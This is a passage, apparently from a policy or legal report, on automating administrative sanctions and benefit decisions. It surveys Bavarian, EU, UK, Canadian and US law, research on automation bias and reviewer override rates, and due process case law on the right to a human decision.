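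The line between sanctions that require a human decision and those that can be automated is also easy to move. A legislature that changes "may withdraw the licence" to "must withdraw the licence after three breaches" removes the official's power to show mercy and clears the way for automation. In Finland, an authority can do something similar on a smaller scale by deciding in advance how it will use its discretion. Neither step requires repealing a rule that a human must make the decision.

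On 2 December 2026, Bavaria's parliament passed a law allowing AI to make discretionary decisions. Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?* reports that, until then, an official had to decide whenever the law left the authority a choice. The bill, Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026), makes this change in two sentences. One permits fully automatic procedures and the use of AI unless other rules provide otherwise, and the other allows a machine to issue an administrative act by itself. The official reasons describe both as clarifications, on the ground that the state's procedure act never prescribed a particular way of working.

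The Bavarian government wants to begin with grants, procurement, admission to markets and simple building permits, which are mostly benefits, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. But the law covers administrative business in general, and the bill's two sentences do not exclude an order to demolish an illegal building, which is discretionary. The government points to safeguards in the state's Digital Act, including regular checks on the systems. The most useful safeguard for a person facing a sanction bars the authority from enforcing a fully automated act immediately unless a statute allows it. In German law a challenge normally suspends an order, so a person who objects in time can usually delay enforcement until a court reviews the order, but a person who does not object gets no such delay.

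The official reasons also treat the new clause as the authorising law that Article 22 of the GDPR requires. That view looks open to challenge after SCHUFA, because the clause is a general permission for every kind of decision and leaves the required safeguards to other statutes.

The association of the state's administrative judges, the Verband der Bayerischen Verwaltungsrichter und Verwaltungsrichterinnen (2026), had objected before the vote. It said it was highly doubtful that an AI working on probabilities could weigh an individual case properly and give the reasons the law requires. It also asked which considerations a court should review if nobody knows how the AI reached its result.

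The first argument is already weak. AI models can now produce a careful weighing of a person's circumstances, with reasons that read like an official's, and they will probably get better at it. The second argument still holds as models improve. When German courts review a discretionary decision, they examine only whether the authority used its discretion lawfully, so they depend on its actual reasons. The reasons a model writes may not be what produced the result. Officials, too, sometimes write reasons to fit a conclusion they have already reached, and Florian Herrmann, the head of the state chancellery, pointed out in the debate that courts overturn human decisions as well. But a judge can question an official about a decision, and the official has duties that a superior can enforce.

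Neither argument addresses refusal. An official with discretion may lawfully decline to act, which is the strongest form of the individual veto. Software could also decline, perhaps more often and more fairly than people do, but whoever sets its instructions could change its answers in every office at once. Clerks who apply fixed rules can still exercise a collective veto by refusing together, but fixed-rule penalties are the easiest to automate and to issue in very large numbers. Automating these penalties while keeping people for discretionary cases therefore removes much of the collective veto first, even if it protects the individual veto where the law recognises it.

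In July 2026 Germany's federal government approved a bill on AI in migration cases that leaves the final decision on asylum applications to a human, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Bundeskabinett* (2026). By October the bill was before parliament, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026). The reasons for requiring a human decision have little to do with discretion. Refugee status is a legal entitlement, so an authority that finds the conditions met must grant it. If discretion were the only test, asylum would be a candidate for full automation. But these decisions depend heavily on whether the official believes the applicant, and the applicant stands to lose a great deal.

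## What the human must do, and what reviewers do in practice

Rules that require an official to take part in a decision often describe the official's task in a word or two, such as "confirm" or "review". Regulators and courts have had to work out how much effort the task requires. Researchers have measured what reviewers do in practice, and the results are mostly discouraging.

### The legal standard

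The GDPR does not state how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. The European data protection authorities answered that question in joint guidelines, which they revised in 2018. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London councils, summarises the guidelines as requiring human involvement that is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines also say that this person should consider all the relevant data. If an official routinely applies a machine's profiles without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

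In the UK a similar test is now statute. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which Parliament added in 2025 while making most solely automated decisions lawful by default, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The article itself explains little, except that anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK data protection regulator, fills the gap. It expects the reviewer to:

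- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer must check every decision, because spot checks leave the other decisions with no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should keep a record of the person's part in it. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager looks at the data before deciding to issue a warning.

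The draft lists fines and penalties among decisions with a legal effect, but excludes outputs that merely apply a rule a human has already set. If software adds a fixed penalty the day after a filing deadline, it may not have made a decision on the ICO's reading, so the question of human involvement would not arise. Penalties of this kind are the easiest to issue in large numbers, so the exclusion could matter more for enforcement than all five criteria.

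None of this guidance is final. The consultation ended on 29 May 2026, according to Slaughter and May, and ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the older version available until the new one replaces it. The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (2026) announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*. In mid-November ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the guidance forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is due to follow, and the regulator was collecting evidence for it that autumn, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

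Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses human oversight through the design of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing and in deciding on public benefits. Its first paragraph, summarised in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the third, the oversight measures depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that will use it.

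The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the copy published by activeMind.legal, these abilities include understanding the system's capacities and limitations, remaining aware of automation bias, interpreting the output correctly, disregarding or reversing it in a particular case, and stopping the system. Another paragraph requires two people to check certain face matches.

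The first four paragraphs require an overseer who can intervene but don't require anyone to approve each decision, so an authority could satisfy them with a person on the loop. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

Canada requires more human involvement in automated decisions that have more serious effects. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, federal departments must fill in a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. At the lower two levels, where effects are at most moderate and usually reversible, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, the department must build in points for human intervention, and a person must make the final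 decision. The directive is a Treasury Board policy, so the government can change it without Parliament's approval.

The Dutch data protection authority issued guidelines on meaningful human intervention in July 2025 (Digital Government, *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making*, 2025). It also fined Uber almost EUR 825 million for using software that suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of poor customer reviews, and closed some permanently (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, October 2026). Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were off. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed.

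The legal question was fairly easy for those suspensions because nobody had reviewed them. It was harder in an Austrian case, where a person formally made the decision. The public employment service had built an algorithm to estimate job seekers' prospects, and the data protection authority banned it in 2020. In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court held that the algorithm did not breach the GDPR because advisers kept full authority over the decision, according to Eurofound (2025). Shoosmiths reports that the controls that persuaded the court included training in independent assessment, routine scrutiny of results, record keeping and discussion of the outcome with the job seeker. PPC Land reports that the ban had effectively shut the algorithm down, so the court presumably had more evidence of the advisers' instructions than of how they used the algorithm in practice.

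These texts reduce to a checklist of five items.

| Requirement | What the reviewer needs | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to change or cancel the penalty without suffering for it | Reviewers must justify an override but not an approval |
| Competence | Knowledge of the law and of how the software fails | Reviewers cannot describe a typical error |
| Information | The evidence itself and anything the person has said | The screen shows only a score or a recommendation |
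| Time | Enough minutes to read the file | The daily quota leaves seconds for each case |
| Record of disagreement | A log of overrides and the reasons for them | Nobody knows the override rate |

The first item depends on an organisation's culture as well as its rules. According to Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO was already advising in 2019 that reviewers must feel confident that they can override the system without penalty. It also warned that routine agreement with the system, without proof of genuine assessment, could make a decision count as solely automated.

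Legal requirements are weakest on the time allowed for review. None of the European guidelines, the UK draft, Article 14 or the Canadian directive sets a minimum. The most specific text is the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary self-assessment from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. It calls for realistic timeframes, a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during review. It also suggests that operators be able to halt a whole system, without reprisal, if they suspect a systemic fault. That would give one official something close to a veto over all of a system's decisions, but only on the ground that the system is malfunctioning.

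### How many reviewers a million penalties need

The number of reviewers an authority needs is the number of penalties multiplied by the time spent on each, divided by the hours one person works in a year. If an authority issues one million penalties a year and each reviewer works 1,650 hours, spending ten minutes on each penalty would take about 167,000 hours, or about 100 full-time reviewers, while spending six seconds on each would take about one.

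Reviewing all 20.9 million files that the French camera system processed in 2024 would take about 2,100 reviewers at ten minutes per file, or about 21 at six seconds. If a reviewer costs €60,000 a year, a ten-minute review costs about €6, while an ordinary French speeding fine is €68 or €135. A state that says it cannot afford real review of its fines is usually choosing to spend the revenue on other things. The cost objection is stronger for small benefit payments, where the state collects nothing.

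Some human reviews last only seconds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that software at Cigna, an American health insurer, picked out claims for refusal and doctors signed the refusals in batches. According to the article, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many US states expect a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine procedures.

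An authority can also shorten the ten minutes by having AI summarise each file. This works well when the summary is right, but the reviewer is then checking one machine's conclusion against another machine's summary of the evidence, and will tend to miss anything both leave out.

The number of reviewers also affects their collective veto, because one reviewer who clears a million cases a year is far easier to replace than a hundred who stop work together.

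### How often reviewers override

In 2014, Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. A clerk asked each person 24 questions and entered the answers, and the software assigned the profile. The clerks had formal authority to change the profile and met every person face to face, much as the Austrian advisers would have done. *Profiling the unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that they changed it in fewer than one case in a hundred. The reasons included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

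Police officers in Spain use a system called VioGén, which estimates the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers may raise the estimate if they think it too low, but an external audit by the Eticas foundation (2022) found that they kept the automatic result in about 95% of cases.

A low override rate can mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping or that the system is very accurate, so it has to be compared with the system's error rate. If the Polish software assigned the wrong profile to 5% of people, clerks who changed 1% of profiles corrected at most a fifth of the mistakes. If it was wrong for only 1%, they might have corrected nearly all of them. Authorities rarely know the error rate, so override figures alone are weak evidence of how well reviewers catch mistakes.

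A high override rate can also be a problem. Kentucky gives its judges a risk score for each defendant and a default recommendation on bail. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges departed from the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

Organisations' reports about their own reviews are of limited use. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The survey covered all kinds of AI, including uses that involve no decisions about people. After speaking to 30 employers about automated recruitment, the ICO concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Chambers notes that employers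 did not realise this.

### Experiments on automation bias

In laboratory studies, the machine's error rate is known because the researchers decide when it is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid and some without. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with about 3% of the same events for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, most students followed it even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

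Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, gave 2,140 members of the public simulated decisions on pretrial detention and government home-improvement loans. Seeing a risk score improved participants' predictions but also changed how much weight they gave to risk relative to other considerations. This shift widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9% and reduced the aid granted in the loan task by 8.3%. In an earlier experiment by the same pair, people could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. The participants were lay people recruited online, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to judges or benefit officers.

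*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments, the first two with 605 and 904 participants and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Each participant made a hypothetical personnel decision about teachers with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The source made little difference, and people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The experiments therefore found no automation bias in that sense, but they did not show that people resist bad advice.

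In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether a machine or an expert gave it. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect this was because the experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had made officials alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers can improve, but it may take a national scandal, and nobody knows how long the improvement lasts.

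Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), at the EU's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers stop an AI system from discriminating. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system programmed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic one. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not remove the professionals' own bias. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

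Language models have made wrong advice more persuasive because they give fluent reasons for it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) report a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered checking its output. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the doctors who received advice without planted errors. Article 14 relies heavily on overseers being aware of automation bias, yet these doctors were misled despite having been taught about the tool's limits. The sample is small, though, and a doctor who has a few minutes for a written case is not in quite the same position as an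 official with a file.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues found much the same in hiring (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025). Their 528 participants chose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations that favoured one racial group. When the bias was severe, participants followed the recommendations up to about 90% of the time. They chose candidates from each group at roughly equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice.

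Better models will make errors rarer, which helps the public but makes the remaining errors harder for reviewers to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An official who has approved several hundred correct fines in a row is in a similar position when a wrong one arrives.

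Overriding an AI's output may not improve accuracy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. Models have improved a great deal since those experiments, so the share of enforcement decisions in which a typical reviewer adds accuracy is probably shrinking. This weakens the case for human review as a way to catch errors, but has little effect on the case for its other purposes, such as keeping officials able to refuse.

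### Oversight as cover for bad systems

In the 2021 study of oversight policies, Green argues that requiring a human reviewer often fails and can also do harm, because it lets governments adopt algorithms they could not otherwise defend. An agency can answer complaints about a secret or inaccurate tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. This reassures the public but does not protect it if that person cannot correct the tool.

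In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing even though the company kept its method secret. The court reasoned in part that the score would not determine the sentence and that judges would use their own discretion. It required written warnings about the tool's limits but had no evidence that warnings help judges spot a wrong score.

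Green would require an agency to justify using any algorithm for a given decision before adopting one, and to show with evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject it. Under this scheme, the Polish labour ministry would have had to test whether clerks could recognise a wrong profile before relying on them to do so.

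The second part of the harm concerns blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents such as the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

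In an office, an inquiry into a wrong penalty would likewise identify the reviewer who spent six seconds before signing it, but not the managers who set the quota or the company that sold the software. The EDPS tries to prevent this by asking organisations to look for the underlying causes of a failure rather than a scapegoat. It also holds that a system which needs frequent human correction to avoid harm should not be used until someone has fixed it, which is close to Green's position.

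### Replies, and designs that help

Some reviewers do catch the machine's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software display wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones the software should have shown. The workers, who had not been told about the fault, were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

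The most likely explanation is that the workers knew things the displayed score did not reflect, because they had spoken to the caller and could read the family's records. A reviewer who sees only the score lacks that information. This suggests that a review held after the person has objected, when there is a new account of the facts to consider, will often catch more errors than a review of the data the machine has already processed. The drawback is that many people never object.

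Green's argument also has a gap. Evidence that reviewers perform badly supports testing them and rejecting some algorithms entirely, but it does not show that an authority will become more careful about the algorithm if it drops the reviewer. A legislature told only that human oversight does not work may simply remove the human, which Green does not propose.

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation can make them less likely to follow wrong advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other designs that make people think before they accept a recommendation. In the experiment, which had 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. People still followed some of the wrong advice, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. If an authority lets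 its staff choose the interface, they will probably choose one that is less effective at reducing reliance on wrong advice.

Another method is to plant errors. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert, and the EDPS checklist recommends something similar for automated decisions. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback. To apply this method to fines, an authority would add a few hundred penalties that it knows to be wrong to each month's files and withdraw any that the reviewers approve. The authority would then know what share of wrong penalties its reviewers let through, which override statistics do not show.

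Such tests reward reviewers for disagreeing with a decision only when it contains a mistake. A reviewer who cancels a correctly calculated penalty because the law behind it is unjust is marked wrong, so an authority that promotes staff on these scores will favour people who catch mistakes but do not refuse to enforce unjust laws.

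## Whether constitutions require a human decision

An ordinary parliamentary majority could repeal most of the rules described so far, but it could not repeal a requirement that courts had found in a constitution. Neither the US Constitution nor the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions human decision-makers in connection with benefits or administrative fines. But both guarantee fair procedures, and some lawyers argue that a procedure cannot be fair without a human decision-maker.

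### Notice, a hearing and someone to hear

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fifth Amendment imposes the same duty on the federal government. Anyone who relies on either amendment must first show that they stand to lose one of these three protected interests. Property can include government benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York could not stop welfare payments without due process, because anyone who met the statutory conditions was entitled to them. The protection lasts only as long as the entitlement does, so a legislature can abolish a benefit for everyone without giving recipients a hearing.

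The state must then give notice and a hearing before an impartial decision-maker. How elaborate the hearing must be depends on the case, and *Goldberg* set a demanding standard. In New York City, a caseworker, a supervisor and, on request, a more senior official already reviewed each file before payments stopped. The Court found this inadequate because recipients could not appear in person or question the witnesses against them, and people with no other income could not wait for the later full hearing. It required advance notice with reasons, an oral hearing to which the recipient could bring a lawyer, and a reasoned decision based only on the law and the evidence presented at the hearing. The decision-maker must not have taken part in the decision under review.

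Nothing on this list expressly requires a person, though in 1970 the justices had no reason to consider anything else. The oral hearing comes closest, since the Court wanted it partly because many recipients could not write effectively and needed to adapt their argument to what the decision-maker seemed to think important. AI systems can now hold that kind of conversation, so this reason no longer clearly excludes them. The impartiality requirement does not exclude them either, although an agency could configure software to favour its own budget.

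The best-known words in favour of a personal decision, "the one who decides must hear", come from the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). Selling agents at the Kansas City stockyards challenged an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that capped their fees. They alleged that the Secretary had signed it without hearing or reading any of the evidence, after merely consulting the department's staff. The Court held that, if this was true, the agents had not received a proper hearing. Assistants could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, but the official who made the findings had to consider and appraise it.

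*Morgan* offers less support for a constitutional rule than that phrase suggests. The Court was interpreting a statute that required a "full hearing", which Congress can amend. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court held that judges should not probe the Secretary's mental processes. An official who signs without looking at the evidence still breaks the rule, but a challenger will rarely be able to prove that this happened.

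Nevada has planned a system for unemployment appeals that would test these limits. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that would process the hearing transcript and documents and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would then sign or revise the recommendation. The system was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Under *Morgan*, software can presumably sift evidence as an assistant would, but a referee who did not conduct the hearing could hardly appraise a transcript in five minutes.

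The right to a jury is a firmer guarantee of a human decision. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have this right when the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, seeks civil penalties for fraud. Jurors are people, so better software would not displace them where the right applies. But lawyers still dispute how far the ruling extends to other agencies, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The Court has long let agencies decide claims to public benefits without a jury, and the civil jury right does not bind the states.

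### The *Mathews* balance, with numbers

George Eldridge lost his disability benefits in 1972 after a state agency reviewed his questionnaire and reports from doctors. He argued that *Goldberg* entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) and set out the test that American courts still use. They weigh:

- the private interest at stake;
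- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra or different safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost partly because disabled workers were less likely than welfare recipients to be destitute. The Court also thought doctors could present most of the relevant evidence well in writing, and that giving a hearing to everyone who asked would be expensive.

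Invented figures can show how the factors interact, although the Court did not reduce the test to a formula. Suppose software proposes to cut 10,000 people's benefits in a year, and 10% of the cuts are wrong. A claimant wants an official to review every cut before it takes effect, at $60 per review. Reviewers would stop 60% of the wrong cuts but also cancel 2% of the correct ones. Each wrong cut does $3,000 of harm to a household, counting hardship as well as lost money, and the state loses $1,500 whenever a reviewer cancels a correct cut. The last column repeats the calculation for software that gets 1% of the cuts wrong.

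| | 10% of cuts wrong | 1% of cuts wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong cuts proposed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong cuts that reviewers stop | 600 | 60 |
| Correct cuts that reviewers cancel | 180 | 198 |
| Harm avoided | $1,800,000 | $180,000 |
| Undeserved payments | $270,000 | $297,000 |
| Cost of reviews | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Net value of review | +$930,000 | −$717,000 |

Review is worth far more than it costs with the weaker software, so a court has a strong reason to require it. But it would cause a net loss with the better software even if it were free, because the reviewers would make more mistakes than they corrected, raising the total number of errors from 100 to 238. On these assumptions, universal review stops being worthwhile once the software's error rate falls below about 5%. The figures overstate the value of review, because reviewers would probably miss a larger share of errors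 when errors are rarer.

The test can even favour using software over human officials. If officials working without software would wrongly cut off 500 of the same 10,000 people, a claimant could argue that the more accurate software is the extra safeguard. It would spare 400 households $3,000 of harm each, and the state would need a good reason not to use it.

Human review on request is easier to justify than human approval of every cut. Suppose 1,000 people object to the better software's decisions, including 70 of the 100 it has wronged. Reviewing their cases costs $60,000. At the same rates as before, the reviewers prevent 42 wrongful cuts, worth $126,000, and cancel about 19 correct ones, which costs about $28,000. This leaves a small net gain of about $38,000. A court could therefore stop requiring a person to approve every cut but still require one on appeal. That would preserve the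 individual veto for people who object and remove most of the collective veto. It would need no constitutional amendment, because the court would be applying the old test to new evidence about accuracy.

Claimants can reply that financial cost alone does not settle the matter, as the Court wrote in *Mathews*. They can also cite *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), where the Court said that due process should also give people a feeling that the government has dealt with them fairly. On that basis, a judge could require a human hearing even if it made decisions no more accurate, though people may come to feel that machines treat them fairly too. Accuracy is also hard to establish. In *Mathews*, the parties put forward reversal rates ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases they counted.

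### What courts have required of algorithms

Houston's school district used a statistical model owned by the company SAS to rate teachers by their estimated effect on pupils' test scores. The district aimed to remove at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Texas law already gave a teacher facing dismissal a hearing examiner, the right to cross-examine witnesses and an oral argument before the school board. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court found that these procedures did not protect teachers from a miscalculated score, because SAS kept its method secret and no one in the process, including the teachers and the district, had the information to check a score and correct it.

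The court let this claim proceed and dismissed the others, including an argument that the scores were irrational, which failed because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge, according to a union press release in Ravitch's *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (2017). A model that teachers could check might have been allowed. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

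In Idaho, software set annual care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. The federal court in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) found that the state had started with 3,512 records and built the tool from only 733 of them, largely because of errors and missing data. State officials themselves estimated that it gave 10% to 15% of people too little. Under an earlier procedure, staff who reconsidered the software's figures had raised 62% of the budgets they looked at, but the state had abolished it. (That is not the software's overall error rate, since people with inadequate budgets were presumably more likely to seek reconsideration.)

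Applying *Mathews*, the court held that the unreliable tool and the weak appeal process violated due process. It ordered the state to plan improvements to the tool and test it regularly. The state also had to write down the standard for raising a budget, explain refusals and let people use their assessment booklets as evidence. Before confirming any reduction, the state had to find each person a competent representative for the appeal. The order therefore added a person to help the claimant, but it did not require the state to abandon the software or bring back the old reconsideration procedure.

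The ACLU of Idaho's case page *K.W. v. Armstrong*, updated in November 2025, reports that Idaho has still not introduced a fair system under the 2016 settlement. The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

Arkansas removed human judgement more directly. For about 17 years, nurses had used their discretion to set disabled people's hours of home care, according to Midpage, a case-summary site. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm that placed people in tiers with fixed hours. The plaintiffs alleged an average reduction of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In 2017 the state supreme court upheld a temporary order against the cuts because the agency had probably failed to give proper public notice of the new rule. The court did not decide whether the constitution required a nurse to set the hours.

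A government can fix such a defect by publishing the rule again. In 2018 a judge barred the algorithm until the agency properly enacted it, then held the agency in contempt over its next attempt, as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. A legislative subcommittee approved the reissued rule, even though its chairman said this was not the system legislators wanted, according to Arkansas Online's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. Arkansas Online also reported that the state supreme court overturned the contempt order.

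When Michigan courts considered automated fraud penalties, they likewise focused on the lack of notice and hearings. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the case about secret risk scores at sentencing, is the American ruling that comes closest to a constitutional requirement for a human decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote that a sentence determined by the score would raise due process problems, because the score describes a group of similar offenders and a defendant is entitled to an individual sentence. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give reasons that support the sentence independently of it. The chief justice added that they may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it.

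A judge can satisfy this rule fairly easily. Loomis's judge cited the risk tools at sentencing as one reason for refusing probation, but later said that the sentence would have been the same without them, and the supreme court accepted this. The court's distinction between group data and individual judgement is also likely to weaken as AI models become able to weigh a defendant's whole file. Human judges also draw on group data of a kind, through their experience of similar offenders.

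### The case for a right to a human decision

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, anticipated much of this in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She showed that programmers can change the law without anyone noticing. In Colorado, they built more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. A hearing is of little use if the hearing officer assumes that the computer is right, so Citron proposed that officers learn about automation bias and explain in detail any reliance on software. She also proposed that agencies test their systems, publish the source code and keep an audit trail of the rules behind each decision.

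Citron also criticised how courts apply *Mathews*. If they consider one claimant at a time, examining the software looks too expensive, but a fault found in one case may affect thousands of people. This is a good answer to the cost side of the balance, but it justifies investigating the software rather than having a person decide each case. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) similarly draws on due process to argue for an individual right to challenge an AI system's decisions.

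Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers whether the state owes people a human decision-maker. Possible grounds include people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of individual decisions, and effects on others. Huq finds no general justification in any of them and suggests that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" may have a better basis. The *Mathews* figures for the better software support the same conclusion.

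Cary Coglianese and David Lehr had already argued from legal doctrine in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that agencies can use machine learning within existing constitutional limits. Officials would still choose the system's objectives, and an agency can measure an algorithm's errors, which helps it satisfy *Mathews*. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese endorses Huq's position and suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI.

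Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the premise that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that judging people involves emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not equipped to handle. This is a better defence of human judgement than an appeal to accuracy, but it needs evidence that overworked officials actually weigh those considerations when they decide benefit cases. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to dignity, and proposes instead a wider set of legal mechanisms to foster human agency.

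New rights also need political support. Shany (2023) finds that advocates of earlier human rights relied on broad political support, as well as moral claims and an analysis of the problem, to gain acceptance for those rights.

Huq and Coglianese make the stronger argument about accuracy, but it does not address the possibility that an official will refuse to enforce a law. A perfectly calibrated machine would apply an oppressive statute to everyone the statute covered. Due process mainly protects people against mistakes and unfair procedures, and it gives nobody a right to an official who might decline to enforce a valid law.

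### Europe: passengers and self-learning software

Article 41 of the EU Charter gives people the right to impartial and fair treatment, to be heard before an adverse measure, to see their file and to receive reasons. It binds only the EU's institutions, although similar general principles apply when national authorities carry out EU law. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before an independent and impartial tribunal. The tribunal was surely meant to have human judges, but they review only the sanctions that people challenge.

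The CJEU has gone further in some security cases. In a 2017 opinion on a planned agreement to share air passengers' data with Canada, it held that a person must re-examine each automated match before the authorities act against the passenger. The court based this on the Charter's rights to privacy and data protection. In 2020 it applied the same requirement to automated analysis of phone and internet records.

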